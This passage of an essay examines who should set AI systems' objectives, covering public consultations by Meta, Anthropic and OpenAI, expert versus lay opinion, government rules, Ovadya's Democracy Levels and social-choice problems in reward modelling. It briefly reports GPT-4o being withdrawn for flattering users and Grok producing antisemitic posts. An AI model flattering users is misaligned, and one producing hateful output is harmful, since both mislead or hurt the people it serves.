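*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a much larger event that Meta held with Stanford University researchers in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. They met in small online groups moderated by software and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without joining the discussions. The share of participants who thought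 that AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, including from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. But participants also became more aware of some problems. Agreement that chatbots copy biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

Chang and colleagues say the results apply to each country's general population. That is optimistic, because the participants came from panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, and only about 9% of those first interviewed took part. Some comparisons also rest on very few people. For example, Spaniards with only a primary education were 30 to 40 percentage points less likely than others to want predictable answers from a chatbot, but the sample included only about four of them.

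The shift towards AI is hard to interpret. People may have lost unfounded fears, or they may have been influenced by hosts who liked the technology. Saha and colleagues found that people with a better understanding of a fairness rule liked it slightly less, which is close to the opposite result. Both findings could be right, because learning about AI can lead someone to welcome it in general but dislike a particular rule. A change of opinion in either direction does not measure competence. To test whether a panel had learned anything useful, the hospital could ask its members to predict which patients each label would favour and check their answers against the records.

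### When AI companies ask the public

Meta chose the countries for its forum and worked with its partners to set the question of what principles should guide a chatbot's dealings with its users. Participants rated 38 proposals, including whether a chatbot may use past conversations or act as a romantic partner. The proposals were grouped under twelve questions, none of which was about whether Meta should offer such chatbots at all. Meta did not have to follow the ratings.

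Anthropic went further in 2023 by training a model on what the public said. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for a model to follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first statements, removed duplicates and turned the statements with broad support into instructions for training.

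Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, and favours statements that every group supports. It scores a statement roughly by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while a statement with 60% support in each scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although both have 60% support overall. This method protects minorities from principles they reject. But it also filters out the questions that divide people most, which a developer still has to answer.

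About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one model on each version, and the two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age, religion and disability. So public input need not make a model worse. The tests don't show whether participants foresaw how their principles would affect a model's answers, since participants voted only on the principles.

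Anthropic trained that model for research. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company later used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released. The clause, which Anthropic added for its Claude 3 models, encouraged respect for the rights of disabled people. The exercise therefore affected a product that many people used, but Anthropic decided which clause to keep.

OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways of consulting the public about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, studied the call for proposals and the teams' reports, and contacted the teams. OpenAI required experiments with at least 500 people and stressed methods that could run online at large scale. Almost every team then produced a variation on Polis. Moats and Ganguly argue that the programme rested on unexamined assumptions, including that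 people should discuss a single general-purpose model and that the goal was agreement on abstract principles.

One team worked with African artists on an image generator that could trace each picture back to the artists whose work had influenced it, so that those artists could be credited or paid. A list of principles for a general chatbot would probably never have produced that idea. Another team tried different voting methods with disabled people in the United States and people in the Global South. The voting method made no significant difference to how satisfied the two groups were, but satisfaction differed between people who trusted AI and people who distrusted it. A chatbot moderated these discussions, which could put off people who distrust AI, whose objections a company most needs to hear.

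In August 2025 OpenAI compared public opinion with the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests, and OpenAI checked whether their rankings matched the Model Spec. It reported that people largely agreed with the document. Where they didn't, the company clarified some rules and postponed other changes. It also rejected a change that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale targeting.

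That may well have been the right decision, but it shows that OpenAI was in charge. OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the requests and decided which disagreements to act on. Participants could only rank the answers they saw, and Zhang and colleagues' survey in five countries found that a set of candidate answers can easily leave out a view that many people hold. High agreement with the Model Spec is therefore good evidence that many people find its rules acceptable, but much weaker evidence that they would have written the same rules.

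### How do experts compare?

Lay people's mistakes count against them only if experts would do better. Experts usually do better on questions of fact. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) presents the physicist Étienne Klein's argument that scientific truth comes from evidence and rigorous method, not from popular agreement. This is a good reason not to let a panel vote on how many sick patients the hospital's software misses.

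Even on factual questions, the size of the experts' advantage depends on the task. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to predict which defendants would reoffend, using short descriptions of real cases from Florida. Individuals were right about 62% of the time, and the majority view of 20 people on each case was right 67% of the time. The COMPAS software was right 65% of the time on the same cases.

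The result also shows how far real crowds can fall short of what Condorcet's theorem predicts. If 20 people each had an independent 62% chance of being right on every case, their majority would be right about 86% of the time. But people relied on the same few facts and made many of the same mistakes. Two years later, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that people did worse than the software when they got no immediate feedback on their predictions, which judges seldom get either.

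Questions of value are different, because experts and the public may disagree without either having the facts wrong. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts found through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%.

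A defender of the technocratic objection could say that the experts are more hopeful because they know more, and perhaps they do know more about what AI will be able to do. But they also chose to work on it, and their jobs are likely to benefit. The survey also found large differences among experts that knowledge doesn't easily explain. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. And 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A government that left these decisions to experts would get different answers depending on which experts it asked.

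The experts and the public held similar views in some ways. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in companies, as did 55% of the experts. Anyone who trusts the experts' judgment because of their knowledge also has reason to take their doubts about the companies seriously.

Doctors and patients may differ about AI for similar reasons. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred AI that could explain itself, whereas the English jurors mostly chose accuracy over explanations in medicine. These results are not directly comparable, because nobody asked the physicians to accept lower accuracy in exchange for explanations. But van der Veer and colleagues also suggest that the two groups have different concerns. A doctor is responsible for a decision and wants to be able to defend it, while a patient already relies on other people's decisions. If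 the hospital asked only its doctors, it could easily mistake what they need for what patients want.

### Consultation without power

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, among the forms she considered tokenism, because people can speak but nothing guarantees that anyone will act on what they say. Most of the exercises described above are forms of consultation.

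| Exercise | Who set the question | Who could ignore the answer |
|---|---|---|
| English juries, 2019 | The organisers, with the bodies that paid for the juries | The data-protection regulator |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | Meta and its partners | Meta |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's comparison, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
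| Swiss assembly, 2025 | The members, within the subject of AI | Swiss politicians |

A jury's findings may have an effect even if nobody has to follow them. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped to pay for the juries and drew on their findings in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. Under that guidance, organisations should consider the context when they explain an AI system's decisions, which is roughly what the juries' votes had suggested.

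Governments don't always keep their promises to act on what citizens recommend. Starting in 2019, the French Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people chosen by lot to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Ter-Minassian recounts that they met for seven sessions over several months, with help from technical and legal experts, and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to submit these "without a filter" to a referendum or parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations. The government's 2021 climate law weakened several important proposals, and most never took effect in their original form.

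Ter-Minassian treats the proposals as evidence that citizens can deal with complex problems. The number of proposals doesn't establish this, since a careless group could also write 149. A better test would be whether the full set would have met the target at an acceptable cost. Some members also felt the experts were steering them, especially when the advice conflicted with what they wanted. The experts may only have been pointing out that a proposal would not work, but it can be hard for members to tell such advice from steering.

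Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that participation needs "teeth", meaning legal and institutional backing that gives the people affected real control, including the option to refuse a system altogether, which designers rarely offer. They agree with Himmelreich that participation takes a lot of resources and that not everyone should take part in everything. They still think it is worthwhile if representatives of the people affected gain some power. By this standard, a consultation that leaves every decision with the company could be a poor use of resources even if it needs few of them.

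Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, looked at why companies offer so little power. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts. The interviewees thought that participation could make AI more beneficial to society, but described several obstacles:

- It takes a lot of money and staff time.
- Separate teams try it on their own, so one team's work has little effect on the rest of the company.
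- Staff worry about exploiting the people who take part.
- Companies have no incentive to be open about what they do.
- Developers often don't know in what setting people will use their system.

Groves and colleagues conclude that participants had no decision-making power and that their work had little lasting effect on the companies. The researchers held twelve interviews, some with people they already knew, so they can't tell how common each obstacle is. The interviews also predate the exercises at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggest that money is now less of an obstacle, at least for the largest companies. In those exercises, the companies still kept the final decision.

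Not knowing the setting also makes it harder for lay people to decide well. The English jurors heard about the same three types of system in each setting. For kidney transplants, nearly all chose the one that gave no explanation, but fewer than a quarter chose it for criminal justice. If the organisers had asked only whether AI decisions in general should be explained, the jurors would have had nothing definite to weigh. A company that wants useful answers about a general-purpose chatbot could likewise ask about specific cases, such as a patient with chest pain or a tenant facing eviction, instead of asking for principles.

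## Who sets AI objectives now, and who should?

Employees of a few companies write the rules for the most widely used chatbots. They consult outsiders, and governments forbid or require some kinds of behaviour, but no public body in the United States has to approve the rules.

### Who writes the behaviour documents

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company calls the document a crucial part of training that directly affects how Claude behaves. The constitution has final authority over Anthropic's other guidance for the model. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, but in *Claude's constitution*, she and Carlsmith, both trained as philosophers, credit many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models.

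The outside help came from experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. In October 2026, Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness* added that the company had spent months consulting religious scholars. Nothing on the public record obliged Anthropic to follow their advice. The company also decides when to amend the text, which it calls a "living document", as *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports.

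OpenAI involves more of its staff. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens have written parts of it, and people from several departments approve the final version. Changes usually follow complaints from the public, problems that staff find in testing, new company policies or new products. Outside comments also influenced an earlier revision, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The Model Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to achieve within about three months, so a current model may not yet follow all of it.

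OpenAI accepts the main claim of the reply from values. It calls decisions about what is "helpful and safe" inherently value-laden, and writes that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It concludes that people should write the rules down where others can read and criticise them, but not that anyone outside the company should approve them.

Companies also set rules for their customers. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* describes the changes to Anthropic's usage policy that apply from 12 November 2026. When Claude makes recommendations that affect someone's health or finances, the policy requires that a qualified person be able to review them and that the person affected know AI played a part. So if the hospital built its chatbot on Claude, Anthropic would have set some of the rules for how the hospital could use it.

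### Where governments choose

China's government sets objectives most directly. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, anyone who offers such a service to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These thresholds limit misses and false alarms, the same two errors that the hospital has to weigh. Officials chose the thresholds, which took the decision away from engineers without giving it to Chinese citizens.

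The United States government has used its purchasing to influence how AI models behave. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritize truth and are ideologically neutral. Developers of these models must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order doesn't cover models sold to other customers, but it may affect them if companies don't want to maintain two versions. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Many Americans would dispute that, so even a rule requiring neutrality needed someone to decide which ideas count as ideology.

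The EU's AI Act bans a few purposes, such as inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. For systems it classes as high-risk, it mostly leaves the objective to the developer. When the rules for those systems take effect, developers will have to record what a system optimises and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. An inspector could then discover that a tool predicts cost rather than illness, but the Act doesn't specify which it should predict.

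### Developers and their advisers

On its own, the technocratic objection favours developers, who know most about what a system can do and can correct it fastest. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and convening an assembly would have taken longer. Under the reply from values, developers keep that advantage but have no special authority to decide how much a chatbot should comfort people and how much it should contradict them.

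Followers of the economist Milton Friedman could add that companies serve society best by pursuing profit, because customers pay for what they value. Ovadya and colleagues answer that this works only if companies pay for the harm they cause others, which generally requires government action. A feed that keeps people watching by making them angry may please advertisers and even the viewers, but other people have to deal with that anger. OpenAI promises to train its models to benefit users, not to raise revenue or keep people online for no good reason. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise only as long as the company keeps it in the document.

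Companies have also struggled to share control when some of their leaders wanted to. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes an ethics board that Google created with nine outside members. The board took two years to set up and had no legal power to block a product. Critics objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman says Google's parent company then lost interest in a plan to give DeepMind a charter requiring it to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions.

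By Suleyman's figures, about 40% of Americans think that trans rights are moving too quickly. Any panel representative of the American population would therefore include several people whose views many of Google's staff would find offensive. A company that isn't prepared for this can still consult the public, but it will probably have trouble accepting the public's decisions.

Experts in ethics already have some of the power that supporters of epistocracy would give them, since philosophers wrote most of Claude's constitution. They are good at noticing when two attractive principles conflict. OpenAI's rules, for example, require its models to be warm and also not to lie, so somebody had to decide whether a chatbot may tell a white lie about a user's poem, and decided that it may not. The technocratic objection supports giving these experts power if they know more about values, but the company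 picks them and could have hired philosophers with other views. A medical council or a university could appoint them instead, which would remove the commercial interest but would not settle which moral traditions are represented.

### Should each user decide?

OpenAI leaves much of a chatbot's behaviour to the person using it. Its Model Spec ranks instructions by where they come from. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, apply whatever anyone asks, so the chatbot should refuse to help someone make a bomb. Most of the other rules are defaults that users can change. The chatbot should go along with a user who asks to be insulted for fun, and it should write a business plan for a tobacco company without lecturing the user.

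People don't need to understand machine learning to know what tone they like, so the technocratic objection has little force here. The reply from values also supports letting users choose, because people with different values then don't have to agree. But if nine in ten users never change a default, the company has in effect chosen for them. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most choices about how they use AI, except when a choice affects society or other people, or when people pick things in the moment that they would reject on reflection. They add that switching to another system can be hard, particularly when a company has built its assistant into a phone or an office program.

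Masley dislikes the idea that a model should reflect majority opinion at all. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If the town votes on every building, the Muslims may never get a mosque, even if they buy the land. He also points to a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-holding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably. He is glad that the leading chatbots' answers about Davis differ from public opinion, and thinks that a model faithful to the median American would give uncertain answers about evolution. He would prefer that communities with very different outlooks each have their own powerful model.

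The mosque example is a good argument against letting a majority choose everybody's chatbot. The poll is a weaker one because respondents answered without preparation, and Masley himself wonders whether some confused Jefferson Davis with Thomas Jefferson. Evolution is a question of fact, which experts would settle anyway under the reply from values. Masley also likes most of the values that chatbots have now, so leaving them alone is easier for him than it would be for a religious conservative. He still wants voters to have a say over AI that could help people build terrible weapons or concentrate power in a few companies, since users can't settle those matters by switching to another product.

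### Conflicts between groups of people

Giving every community its own model would be expensive. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, explains why so few organisations can afford to build a leading one. He uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, which predicts a language model's error from N, the number of its adjustable internal settings, and D, the amount of text it learns from:

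error = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀.

A and B are constants, and L₀ is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Halving the first term takes about 7.7 times as many settings, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much text. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by July 2025, much of which it spent on computing power. A community could adapt an existing open model far more cheaply, but Christian and colleagues' work on Gemma and Llama suggests that the adapted model would inherit some of the original's values.

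AI systems optimize measurable objectives, and Kasy argues that people who object to a system usually dislike its objective rather than its mistakes. Suppose an employer uses software to reject applicants who seem likely to join a union. Making the software more accurate would help the employer but hurt those applicants. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective, so Kasy wants institutions that give a say to the people whom automated decisions affect. He thinks talk of a conflict between humans and machines distracts from these conflicts between groups of people.

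Kasy is right about the union software. His account fits the flattering version of GPT-4o less well, because hardly anyone wanted the result. A system that doesn't reliably pursue the objective it is given is also a problem for whoever chose that objective, so a person can worry about both machines and their owners. Kasy's other example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which produced antisemitic posts in the summer of 2025. He treats this as an owner's values entering a model, but xAI apologised and blamed a faulty change to the chatbot's instructions. The episode therefore shows how quickly a company can change a chatbot that millions of people use, but not that its owner wanted those posts.

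Kasy gives a more original reason for doubting that individual choice can resolve such conflicts. Suppose a health insurer asks volunteers for their medical records to learn to predict a disease from publicly available facts. It uses differential privacy, a method that adds enough randomness to hide whether any particular person took part, so each volunteer can safely agree. But the insurer still learns the pattern, and can then refuse to cover anyone who fits it, including people who never volunteered. Controlling their own records gave people no control over how the insurer used the pattern. The same is true of the hospital's software, which ranks new patients by what it learned from earlier ones.

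Kasy answers the technocratic objection by saying that AI's technical details may be complicated, but maximising a measurable objective is a simple idea. This is plausible for the hospital, where "predict cost" takes one sentence to explain, though Obermeyer and colleagues needed a study to discover what it did to Black patients. It is less plausible for Claude's constitution, which is 84 pages long by Mint's count.

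### A right to AI

In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose that the people affected by AI should have a right to a say in it, as *The urban right to AI* does for city residents. Existing rights, such as a right to an explanation, help one person deal with one decision. The right to AI would let communities help set a system's objectives, how it uses data and what risks it may run. Mushkani and colleagues borrow the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should shape their city instead of leaving it to planners and markets.

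One adaptation of Arnstein's ladder of participation has four tiers. At the bottom, people are consumers who can fill in a survey. On the second tier, private companies take some account of user feedback. On the third, governments set the rules. At the top, citizens have considerable authority, for instance through assemblies and jointly owned data, but experts keep a role, particularly over technical settings in fields such as medicine and aviation.

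People who live with a system often know things its designers don't, and they bear its consequences, so the case for including them is strong. But the ladder misleadingly ranks control by citizens above control by government, although an elected government is one of the main ways citizens control anything. A neighbourhood assembly of forty people may be closer to residents than a parliament and still represent fewer of them. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that communities may lack the money or training to use their power, and that local control could entrench local prejudices or leave a country with incompatible rules.

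It is also hard to say who is affected. The hospital's list matters to patients who get a place, those who miss one, their families, the nurses and whoever pays for the programme. Sometimes the answer depends on the choice itself. For example, people who live far away may have little at stake until somebody proposes counting travel time. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, supports control by the people who take part in an activity, use its results or feel its effects, but admits that nobody can define this group precisely and that it may change quickly. He also thinks states are very unlikely to give votes to non-citizens, however much a foreign country's AI affects them.

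### Legislatures and agencies

Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants states to have a large role because they can enforce laws and voters know who represents them. At a minimum, he wants the government's own AI systems to be public knowledge, have a basis in law and answer to a supervisor independent of the executive. Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam have all provided for public registers of such systems. He also wants governments to ask whether a system should exist before they use it. By the time officials in Kentucky withdrew faulty software for detecting welfare fraud, the automation had already eroded social workers' skills, and punishing the designers would not have restored those skills.

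A legislature has the best claim to set an objective for a whole country, since every adult citizen can normally vote for its members and it can bind every company at once. The reply from values supports this, but the technocratic objection is a real difficulty because few legislators could say what follows from a particular label or threshold. They usually deal with it by setting broad aims and leaving the details to an agency.

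In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) set out how agencies could do this. (This is Deirdre Mulligan, not Thomas Mulligan, the philosopher who criticised Estlund.) They want agencies to have technical staff as well as knowledge of their own field, and to involve the people affected while a system is still being developed. On this model, a health agency would oversee the hospital's software, because the agency already knows about unequal access to care and has legal duties to patients.

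They oppose a single regulator for all AI. The aviation agency that Congress created in 1958 dealt with one industry, whereas AI is used in nearly all of them. A regulator that dealt only with a handful of very rich companies would also be easy to capture, meaning that the companies could get it to serve their interests. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that he supported a new agency to license the most capable systems. Two years later he asked for a light-touch federal framework instead. A company's support for a new regulator is therefore unreliable, though his change of position doesn't show that the regulator would have been a bad idea.

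Mulligan and Bamberger also describe a way around the technical barrier. To protect privacy, the US Census Bureau planned to add random noise to its published statistics, which makes figures for small areas less accurate. It released sample datasets made with different versions of the method so that people who used the figures could see how each version would affect the data. The hospital could do the same with last year's patients, publishing how many people with kidney disease or without a car would have been given a place under each label. Patients could then argue about the results without learning how to train a model.

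Agencies are vulnerable because they depend on whoever runs the government. Mulligan and Bamberger take their examples from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan held a senior technology post. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies know more about their systems than regulators do, can act faster and operate across borders, and that some governments are not very democratic themselves. China's rules support the last point. These are good reasons for companies to involve the public without waiting for a law, but companies that do so voluntarily can stop.

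### From advice to control

Mini-publics fit the reply from values closely. Their members can weigh one aim against another without having to win votes or sell anything, and they have days to question experts, which answers much of the technocratic objection. But the public did not elect the members and cannot vote them out. A patient who was not chosen in the lottery has no more control than before, and must trust that the members included people in her position.

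Kasy suggests groups chosen by lot that meet regularly, or liquid democracy, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to anyone they trust, who can pass it on. A patient might give a nurse her vote on the label but keep her vote on when nurses visit. Liquid democracy can give knowledgeable people more influence without giving anyone permanent authority. It could also give a few well-known people thousands of votes.

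Any such body's influence depends on what happens to its decisions. The Democracy Levels from Ovadya and colleagues describe six degrees of power that a company or government might hand over, using the example of rules on how an AI system may persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the company's decision when asked | The process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
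| L2 | Writes a complete decision that applies by default | The company adopts the rules as written, unless it amends or vetoes them by a method fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules, unless a procedure fixed in advance finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, and binds the company | The company's plan to release a certain kind of model triggers a new round of rule-making |
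| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Democratic bodies that check one another decide what should trigger a review and who should conduct it |

Self-driving cars inspired the scale, in which the company, like the human driver, gradually gives up control. Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums at L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 by deciding beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would reject any, and L3 by promising to adopt the result. One organisation can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts may stay online, reaches L4 for those rulings because they bind the company, though its members do not represent the public. Its broader policy advice is only L1.

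A higher level isn't always better, because L3 would bind the company to a badly informed decision if the panel had heard only from the developer's own witnesses. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether the members were representative and well informed, whether the company can legally commit itself, and whether outsiders are watching. A company can also limit how much control it gives up, for example by making a decision binding for two years. The exception for infeasible decisions at L3 needs particular care, because someone with technical knowledge has to say what is infeasible, and a company that dislikes a rule will be tempted to judge it infeasible. Engineers from outside the company could make that judgment instead.

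Ovadya and colleagues don't prescribe which decisions belong at which level, but they think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when three conditions hold:

- The decision has effects on third parties that the decider does not bear.
- The people affected cannot easily or reasonably opt out.
- The stakes are high enough to justify the cost of a democratic process.

The choice of how formally a chatbot writes fails all three tests. The hospital's label passes them, because it moves places from some patients to others, a patient can leave the list only by giving up her chance of extra care, and people's health depends on it. Rules on persuasion also pass, because someone who never uses a chatbot still has to live under a government that other people chose after talking to one. The two English juries paid their 36 members £18,000 in total, not counting staff and witnesses, which is a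 lot for a small clinic but very little for a company that trains leading models.

These conditions help show when a company should give up power, but not who should receive it. An elected legislature could meet the need as well as a panel could, but it might have worse motives when setting rules on political persuasion, because its members won office under the existing rules and may not want to change them.

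### How to combine people's answers

Even when everyone agrees to ask the public, someone has to combine their answers into one. Suppose a company lets three people choose what its social media feed should maximise.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Contact with friends | Reliable news | Time on the site |
| Ben | Reliable news | Time on the site | Contact with friends |
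| Chloe | Time on the site | Contact with friends | Reliable news |

Amara and Chloe prefer friends to news, Amara and Ben prefer news to time on the site, and Ben and Chloe prefer time on the site to friends. Whichever objective the company picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative, so it can't just do what the majority wants. The hospital's patients, doctors and managers had the same circular preferences, which allowed the chair to decide the result. A reward model trained on these comparisons would hide the problem, because each objective wins half of its comparisons. The model would give all three the same score and predict an even split on every pair, when the real split is always two to one.

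The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule escapes this kind of trouble completely. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
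- No single person always gets their way.

Many familiar rules break the third condition. Suppose five people rank three styles for a chatbot. Three put frank first, tactful second and brief third, while the other two put tactful first, brief second and frank third. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, tactful wins with seven points to frank's six. But three of the five prefer frank to tactful, so frank would have won if brief had not been an option. Someone can therefore change the winner by adding an option that has no chance of winning.

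The standard way of training a reward model behaves like this points system when people compare every pair equally often. With these five people, it would give tactful the highest score and predict that about 58% prefer tactful to frank, although only 40% do. Tactful may still be the better compromise, because two people put frank last and nobody put tactful last. But choosing between a compromise and the majority's preference is a value judgment, and a developer who uses the standard method has made it, perhaps without knowing.

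Even given Arrow's theorem, some rules for group decisions can be better than others, and groups can decide sensibly in some cases. For example, people may differ only over how much of one thing they want, such as the share of sick patients that software may miss. If each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal, no majority would replace the median ideal with another option.

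*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose deliberately how to combine people's judgments. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, can help developers decide whom to ask, what to ask them and which rule to use to combine the answers. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the theory could also show how democratic current training methods are.

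One lesson from voting theory is that similar options can split the vote, which matters especially for chatbots because developers can easily generate several nearly identical answers. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a frank answer and 40 prefer a tactful one. If the developer offers two nearly identical frank answers and one tactful answer, then asks everyone for a single favourite, the frank answers may get 30 votes each and lose to the tactful one, which gets 40. A developer who knows about the problem can use a voting rule that prevents it or remove the near-copies first.

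Publishing the rule doesn't settle who should choose it. A developer could run the same answers through several reasonable rules and publish all the results. If the results agree, the choice of rule hardly matters. If they differ, the developer should explain to people why it prefers one rule, and the explanation will be easier to believe if the developer chose that rule before seeing the answers.
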